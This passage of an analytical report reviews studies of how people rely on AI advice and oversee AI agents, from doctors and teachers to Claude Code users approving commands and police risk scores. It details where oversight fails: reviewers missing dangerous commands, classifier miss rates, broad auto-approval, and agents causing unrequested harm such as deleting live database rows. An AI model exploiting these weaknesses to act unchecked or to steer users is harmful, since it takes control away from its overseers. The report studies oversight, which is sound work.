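It is plausible that confidence started falling before trust did, but the evidence is thin. Across both groups, participants' confidence after seeing the AI's answer and their trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount over the experiment, 0.35 and 0.37 points. Trust ratings varied much more from person to person, and participants gave them only after every fifth case, so a drop in trust was harder to detect and may have started just as early.

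The last block is also hard to interpret because, besides making the AI less accurate, the researchers paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so there was no comparison group that started with a bad AI. The experiment therefore shows that a deteriorating AI can make doctors perform worse, but not whether its good start increased this effect.

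Giving people feedback on their performance may not make their trust follow reliability either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback while an automated system became either more or less reliable. Their trust fell in both cases, but their performance rose and fell with the system's reliability, most strongly when the system was getting worse.

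### When outcomes contradict the AI

Feedback in medicine is usually less direct than being told the right answer. A doctor sees whether a patient recovers, but some patients recover without treatment and others don't recover with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied whether doctors could learn from such outcomes that an AI was wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another.

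Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment, it didn't work at all. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

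| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Right answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed, despite the outcomes, that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group. The AI had no early successes here, since its labels were meaningless from the first patient, so the doctors must have trusted it from the start. In the first experiment, which also measured attitudes, doctors who liked AI more or thought this system more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels.

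Part of the reason is that a single recovery is weak evidence about whether the labels are right. Suppose a doctor thinks the drug will cure 80% of highly sensitive patients and 60% of the others if the labels are right, and 70% of everyone if they are meaningless. When a "less sensitive" patient recovers after taking the drug, that outcome is only 1.17 times as likely if the labels are meaningless as if they are right (70% against 60%). A laboratory test that shows directly whether each label is right gives stronger evidence. If the AI is supposed to get 90% of labels right, a wrong label is five times as likely if it is really guessing as if it is performing as expected (50% against 10%).

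A doctor would typically need to treat about 120 patients to give odds of 20 to 1 that the labels were meaningless, but would need only about six laboratory tests to give the same odds. The average doctor in the first experiment treated about 44 patients, whose outcomes would typically favour meaningless labels by only 3 to 1. A doctor who began 80% sure that the labels were right should therefore have finished about 57% sure.

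The calculation depends on how much the doctor expects the labels to matter. If she expected the drug to cure 90% of one group and 50% of the other, the results from the same 44 patients would typically have produced odds of more than 200 to 1 against the labels. But the doctors' final ratings for the two groups differed by only about 19 points, close to the smaller difference. Their belief in the labels in the first experiment was therefore wrong but not clearly unreasonable.

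Chance can't plausibly explain the doctors' ratings in the second experiment. The average doctor treated about 34 patients and left about 26 untreated, and the same share recovered in both groups. With those numbers, chance could make a useless drug appear to raise recovery by about 20 points, but hardly by the 47 or 68 that the doctors reported. In both experiments, the doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have counted how often treated patients recovered without considering how often untreated patients did.

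The labels also affected which evidence the doctors saw. The doctors gave the drug to fewer of the patients labelled "less sensitive", so they had less chance to see it work in that group. In both experiments, doctors who gave it to more of these patients rated it as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57).

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a sensible policy for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease. Medical training teaches them to work within established classifications and protocols, and they may have assumed that someone had already tested this one. In real practice, a doctor would also know each patient's history and could notice that a label didn't fit. But deference to the labels explains the doctors' choices of treatment better than it explains their final ratings of how well the drug had worked, which they could have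 based on the recoveries they had seen.

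## Experiments on people reviewing AI output and agent actions

Unlike the doctors in the drug experiments, who could at least see whether their patients recovered, a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands often sees only that the work continues. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of review.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study using Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937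 of the same commands (89%), and its catch rate did not fall in longer sessions.

### Why so few testers objected

The decline during the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, since testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 if they had kept up their early rate of 17%. Some of the decline may have come sooner, because a tester who has approved ten safe commands has had time to form a habit. But most people seem to have hardly checked from the start.

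The rarity of dangerous commands is also a poor explanation for such a low rate. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 4, which means she could tell dangerous commands from safe ones 98% of the time if both were equally common. Even if only 2% of commands are dangerous and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, her best policy catches 85% of the dangerous ones. If the commands really were "clearly dangerous", the testers probably didn't read them or didn't care what happened.

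The participants worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little reason to mind if a file was deleted. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual. I would not take 13.6% as an estimate for programmers protecting their own code.

### The decline from 17% to 5%

Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late. If the catch rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, the overall rate implies that at most roughly 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, and possibly far fewer. If the late group had 200 people, an observed catch rate of 5% would put the true rate between about 2% and 9%. With 40 people, the true rate could be as high as 17%, so the catch rate might not have declined.

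The late group may also have contained a different mix of people. Someone who approves every prompt within a second gets through more of them in an hour than someone who reads them. If fast clickers were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, the late catch rate would be lower even if nobody became less careful during the session. A better design would assign each tester an early or late swap at random and compare only people whose sessions reached 50 prompts.

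If the decline is real, its cause is still unclear. Learned trust, rare errors and fatigue could each explain it, and Anthropic reports no comparison that would separate them, such as sessions with a break or a switch to an unfamiliar agent. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we can't tell whether they became worse at spotting danger or more reluctant to object.

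### People and the classifier missed the same commands

The classifier did far better, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it announced in the same post that the classifier would replace manual approval by default for many users. A fair comparison also needs the classifier's false-alarm rate in these sessions, which Anthropic does not report. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones its engineers had in mind when they built the classifier, the 89% figure overstates the classifier's performance.

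The published totals do show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers tended to miss what the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup as well as a poor first line of defence. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

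### An early record that made no difference

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on correcting an AI's data entry. The experiment varied the AI's early accuracy, whereas Anthropic did not vary what testers saw before the dangerous command. Each of 2,784 online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. They checked each figure against its table and marked it as correct or incorrect. The first three figures were all right for some workers and all wrong for the others. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, in random order.

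The first three figures had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. With roughly 1,400 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

By Laplace's rule, a reviewer should expect a 20% chance that the next answer is wrong after three right answers in a row, and an 80% chance after three wrong ones. But Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during the task, so workers could learn the AI's record only from their own checks. Jones and colleagues found that an advisor's record made no significant difference unless people learned the right answers.

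The experiment could also have missed a short-lived effect. More than half of the later figures were wrong, so anyone checking them soon found errors regardless of what they had seen at the start. A difference confined to the first of the seven tables would also barely change the average across them. Three early successes are far fewer than the hundreds a reviewer might see at work. The result is evidence against a lasting first impression in a short task with many errors, but I don't think it shows much more than that.

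Workers sped up, from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest. They may have become more practiced or less careful. Everyone also began with the same three tables, which may have needed more time than the others.

### When objecting takes more work than approving

Beck and colleagues also required some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A model that adjusted for workers' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy.

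The paper's abstract presents this as a loss of engagement, which seems too strong. The workers caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so they may have looked just as closely but needed stronger evidence before objecting. That could still be a problem where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Permission prompts are also unbalanced, because approving takes one click, while refusing may mean working out what the agent should do instead.

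About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. The design favoured them because four of the seven figures were wrong. In a queue where 2% of items are bad, the same suspicion might produce far more false alarms than caught errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference.

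The type of error mattered much more than any of the conditions. Workers caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, which a reviewer who doesn't know the rules will miss however alert she is.

### Which kinds of help raise over-reliance

Fact-checking an AI's sentences is closer to the rating work that goes into training language models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared online workers with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual workers were right 75.1% of the time.

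The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then tested whether the AI's output could help people with these hard sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of it or none at all. Jain and colleagues say that raters over-relied if they did worse than unaided raters on sentences that the AI got wrong. The table shows the main results:

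| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Significantly better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
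| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing cases (debate) | No significant change | No significant change |

People over-relied on the AI when its verdict came with reasons or a confidence score, even though the interface warned them in several places that the AI could be wrong. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters still had to reach a verdict themselves. The difference between displays isn't clear-cut, though, because at least one of those that gave a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict may have come close to a significant loss.

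Showing the quotations, reasoning and verdict together raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points on the sentences that the AI got right. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so the same display must have lowered accuracy by something like 20 points on the others. The losses roughly cancelled the gains because the AI was wrong on 40% of these sentences. If it were wrong 10% of the time and the two effects stayed the same, raters would gain about 11 points on average. A display that causes over-reliance can therefore still improve overall accuracy.

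There was under-reliance too. Even with the most persuasive display, raters were wrong about 14% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly.

### Practice can make the same advice harmful

Jain and colleagues also measured change over time by retesting the same pool of workers once they had more practice. Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate on the hard sentences, an effect equivalent to a fall from 75% to about 69%.

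This could happen without any growth in trust. Suppose a rater adopts the AI's verdict on 30% of hard sentences, where the AI is right 60% of the time. If she would have been right 70% of the time alone, deferring lowers her accuracy by 3 points. If practice raises her own accuracy to 77%, deferring just as often lowers it by about 5 points.

Some of the improvement between waves may come from weaker raters dropping out. Shifts in people's standards can also affect the comparison. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' ratings of the same research idea were unstable over time.

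Practice also weakens the evidence for one of the paper's main claims. Combining the AI with raters who saw quotations gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when it was combined with unaided raters. But the raters who saw quotations worked later, and some may have taken part before. In the last wave, combining the AI with unaided raters gave 90.3%, so practice may explain about half of the two-point gain.

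### Critiques and debates

The debate condition was a limited test of the idea, because raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, with no rebuttals. They did about as well as people without help, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored both arguments.

Jain and colleagues summarise experiments from 2022 and 2023 which had already found that debate helps human judges only when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as when only they can read the relevant text. Raters who can search the web don't have that disadvantage, so it isn't surprising that debate added little. In 2024, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques pointing out flaws in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. None of these findings shows whether judges come to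 rely more on a critic or debater as its track record grows.

Since then, researchers have focused more on what people can add to an AI's judgment. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining human and AI judgments helps only if people and the AI make different errors and there is some way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining their judgments gained 0.4 points. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers were right and the classifier wrong on only 0.6% of the commands.

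Working with an AI can still make people much more accurate. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as phishing. Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. Bono works for Microsoft. The figure also doesn't measure how much the analysts checked the agent's work. If the agent was more accurate than the analysts, they could have improved just by agreeing with it.

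### Teachers reviewing an AI's grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people simply defer to AI, which would mean leaving even its obvious mistakes alone. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

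| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Grade too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When teachers thought an overly harsh grade came from the AI, they removed a little under half of the error on average, compared with a little over half when they thought it came from a colleague. The raw difference between the two labels was 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.3 points, or 22%, which was statistically significant.

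For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is very imprecise, and teachers may have deferred to the AI as much as they did for harsh grades. Perhaps more strikingly, they corrected lenient grades less than harsh ones under either label, even with the list of correct answers in front of them. Some may just have been unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers left the AI's harsh grade unchanged because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. I find this explanation weak. The teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations. They were also slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all. Doctors likewise followed the drug labels regardless of their attitude to AI, so people's general opinions of AI may not predict well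 how they respond to a particular recommendation.

Each teacher reviewed a single exercise, so the experiment can't show whether a teacher who has seen fifty fair grades from an AI would correct the next unfair one less.

### Judgment calls without a right answer

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent keep the important decisions for themselves, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

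The analysts had to choose between defensible methods at four points. One choice, according to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin tosses.

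Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because the coin was fair, they would have agreed with the agent half the time even if they had ignored it. If in each case they either followed the agent or decided independently of it, they followed it about 72% of the time.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the agent's assigned preferences may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based on those preferences were correct for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

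The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks its experts how much they relied on AI could therefore get sincere but badly wrong answers.

Many analysts may have had no opinion to defend. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, says that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, so a lack of opinion doesn't fully explain the agent's influence.

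Both options were defensible, so following the agent does not count as over-reliance. It may have been a sensible way to save effort on a close call. The agent's role was also unusual, because its hidden instructions told it to argue for one side. The study used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. They did not test whether deference grew with experience, and because the task had no right answer, the analysts had no record of success to learn from.

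Deferring to AI on close decisions matters more when many people use the same system. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preference made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If two analysts each use that agent and reach the same recommendation, the second analysis adds much less reassurance than it appears to.

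## Records of deployed systems

Most people in these experiments had little at stake in the work they reviewed. Records from real products and public services cover people working on their own projects, or making decisions about someone's safety, sometimes for years. But the records rarely include the right answer, so they are more useful for measuring how often people accept an AI's work than for judging how often they should accept it.

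### Approvals in Claude Code

Until mid-August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent from the experiment with 1,053 testers, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic was reporting an acceptance rate of 97%.

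An acceptance rate of 97% is compatible with careful checking and with almost none, as the two reviewers near the start of this report illustrate. The rise from 93% is just as ambiguous. Suppose that 7.1% of commands were bad in March, and that users stopped 80% of the bad ones and 1.4% of the good ones. Either of two changes would have produced the August figure:

| | March | August, if the agent improved | August, if users checked less |
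|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commands that are bad | 7.1% | 2% | 7.1% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 24% |
| Acceptance rate | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Bad commands approved, per 1,000 | 14 | 4 | 54 |

Anthropic released more capable models between the two posts, so the agent probably made fewer mistakes. But neither post estimates how many of the commands were bad, so the share of bad commands that reviewers caught is unknown.

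The automated checker in Cursor, a rival to Claude Code, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, after other rules have let many routine ones through. If the commands in Claude Code's prompts are similar, the 3% that users refuse is about the right share, though they may be refusing the wrong commands.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, a much higher rate than for commands, so they haven't fallen into a habit of approving whatever the agent proposes. It is less clear that they read plans more carefully than commands. Someone may reject a sound plan because it made her realise she wanted something else, which rarely happens with a command to run the tests. Even a reviewer who gave both the same attention would reject plans more often if they needed changing more often.

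### Permissions granted in advance

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules that allow any command, and another 43% have rules that allow a program such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

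These rules also affect the acceptance rate, because it counts only the prompts that people still see. Suppose a user refuses 30 of every 1,000 commands and then writes a rule that covers 500 of the safe ones. She now refuses 30 of the remaining 500, so her acceptance rate falls from 97% to 94% although her judgment hasn't changed. The spread of narrow rules should therefore have pushed the overall rate down. The rate rose instead, probably because a better agent, less checking or a different mix of users outweighed this effect. Broad rules may not lower the rate, because they also remove risky prompts.

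Granting permission in advance can be sensible when a programmer is working on a disposable copy of her project, because she loses little if the agent deletes a file. But her rule may stay in place when she moves on to work where a mistake would be serious, and the acceptance rate won't include the commands she didn't see.

### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic has also looked for harm that approval failed to prevent, comparing sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether to allow them. The researchers used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage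 comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

Of the manual sessions, 6.3% involved harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automatic ones. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages come closer than an acceptance rate to measuring the errors that reviewers miss, but they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often manual and auto-mode sessions are flagged. If its system flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 sessions per 100,000 compared with 6.3 in manual mode. Nothing in the post suggests that the flagging rates differ this much, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

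Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when changing important live systems. Users who follow this advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, so a slip there is more likely to cause serious damage. Many users have granted broad permissions, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve.

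In the March post, Anthropic made a more modest case for the classifier, which had let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later comparison is with typical users, who may be much less careful.

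### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it stops or the user interrupts it.

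Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people oversee the agent, in which they stop approving each step and instead watch it, ready to step in when something goes wrong. The first trend alone looks like declining scrutiny.

The switch to automatic approval explains some of the extra interruptions, because users who no longer approve each command can't object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. But it probably doesn't explain all of them. If new and experienced users interrupted at the same rate within each mode, and sessions in both modes had equally many turns, the two groups' overall rates would require interruptions in about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. A gap that wide is possible but seems implausible, so experienced users probably interrupt more within at least one mode.

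Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but this doesn't mean they catch a larger share of its errors, because users also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the agent made three times as many errors on those tasks and users corrected twice as many, the catch rate would fall by a third even though users were interrupting more often.

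To step in, a user also has to be watching. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A log of interruptions can't show whether the user was reading the agent's output during such a long turn. Late corrections are often good enough, since only 0.8% of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions would still take about eight that can't be undone.

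People seem to be less involved where errors are harder to spot. In the same customer data, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step also becomes impractical as tasks grow longer, so trust does not explain the whole gap.

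### Who is still there after 750 sessions

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". The share could also rise because people who don't approve automatically are more likely to stop using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using it, and 20 always approve automatically while 80 never do. If all 20 still use it after 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share approving automatically has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

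The people at the far end of the chart are unusual. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would distinguish a change in their habits from a change in who keeps using the system.

The agent was changing too. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The fall in interventions is harmless if the agent needed less correcting. For outside users, it would be useful to compare newcomers with experienced users who worked with the same model in the same week on similar tasks.

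The rise in interruptions suggests that most experienced users are probably not simply neglecting oversight. It is not known whether watching works as well as approving each step, but approving each step may not work very well either, since few of the testers refused a dangerous command.

### Risk scores in Spain and Poland

Public agencies have used computer-generated advice for much longer than programmers have used coding agents. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by her partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a form, the program calculates a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the police give her. The program uses a fixed formula and doesn't learn from new cases.

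Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (AlgorithmWatch, 2020) cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024). Reliance may have barely changed in that decade, or officials may have been repeating the old result. Either way, the published figures show no sign of drift. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist long in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust its result, but this was his impression and not a measurement.

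An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias leads professionals to disregard their own judgment. They may be right, but the override rate is weak evidence of this because the program's result already contains some of the officer's judgment. It depends on answers she enters, such as whether the man is extremely jealous. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, and then have no need to override it.

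Later events don't show which scores were wrong. The Star reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, reported further harm. Those ratings may still have been reasonable, since a low risk isn't zero. And if an officer raises a woman's risk level and the extra protection prevents an attack, the record will look as though she never needed the protection.

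In 55 of the 98 killings that a judicial review examined, VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Most women in the system receive one of those ratings, so many of the deaths would come from those groups even if the scores were informative. Most officers will also never handle a case that ends in a killing. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025) reports that the system has 31,352 police users, who have made over 7.1 million assessments. By 2024, at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. If a different officer had handled each case, fewer than 1% of the users would have seen one. An officer's own experience will therefore suggest that low scores are safe, whether or not she should have questioned more of them.

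Prisons in Catalonia use a similar system, RisCanvi, to help decide on matters such as parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says that the staff who validate its results agree with them in at least 95% of cases. A 2014 report found that RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the inmates who reoffended and 43% of those who didn't. Among the inmates with those ratings, 82% did not reoffend.

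These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, about 410 had ratings that didn't match the outcome, while validators who agree 95% of the time change at most 50 ratings. Even if every change were correct, they would fix only about one in eight of the mismatches. Validators couldn't be expected to find all 410, because the future is uncertain and a medium rating isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend. But when agreement is this high, human review can make little difference to the accuracy of the ratings.

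Overrides were even rarer in Poland, where job centres used a program from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could receive. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the program's choice in fewer than 1% of cases, which is close to having no human review. This low rate doesn't show that clerks learned to trust the program, because overrides were already this rare within about a year of its introduction.

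### Staff who noticed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screen calls about suspected child abuse with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some scores that differed from what its model should have produced. This gave researchers a set of known errors, which most records lack. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) identified those cases and examined what the staff had done.

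Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. So people can keep some independent judgment under a real workload. These staff could base their judgment on what the caller had told them about the situation. A programmer looking at an unfamiliar command may have no comparable source of information.

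The researchers knew what the model should have calculated, but this didn't tell them whether a child was in danger. The faulty scores may also have been easier to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes, since they could contradict facts the staff already knew. The study therefore shows that staff noticed when the system malfunctioned, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice errors when the system worked as designed.

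### Reliance that falls with use

In some places, people have used an algorithm's advice less over time. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when making bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but that the change shrank over time as they returned to their old habits.

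The hot stove effect may be part of the reason. A judge is likely to hear about it if she releases someone with a low score who then commits a crime, but she never finds out if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Her experience would then make lenient advice look worse than it is. But judges might also have reverted simply because the law required them to consider the score, not to follow it.

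Doctors' use of an AI system fell much faster in a four-week trial in a hospital emergency department, described in *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026). The system, SHAKED, combined several language models. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the trial, although expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

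Use also fell within shifts, as the odds that a doctor would open the software dropped by 28% with each additional hour. A doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have had a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the trial's figure is for hours on shift, and later hours may also be busier or bring different patients. Fatigue during a shift also can't easily explain the fall from week to week, since doctors normally rest between shifts.

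The doctors may have been learning what the system was good for. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiologists, so they hadn't lost interest altogether. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours whether or not their unit had the AI, and consultations were not significantly faster with it. An appropriate suggestion is of little use to a doctor who already planned to do the same thing. The decline in use would count as under-reliance only if the suggestions doctors didn't look at would have improved their decisions, and the published figures don't show whether they would have.

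These cases may not contradict the rising approval of coding agents, because the easiest choice differs from job to job. An emergency doctor saves effort by not opening the AI, a programmer by approving the command, and a clerk by leaving the program's category unchanged. People who are busy or have lost interest may therefore rely less on an AI they have to consult and more on one whose work they have to stop. The Allegheny staff are a partial exception, since they sometimes made the extra effort to ask a supervisor.

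### What users say about their own checking

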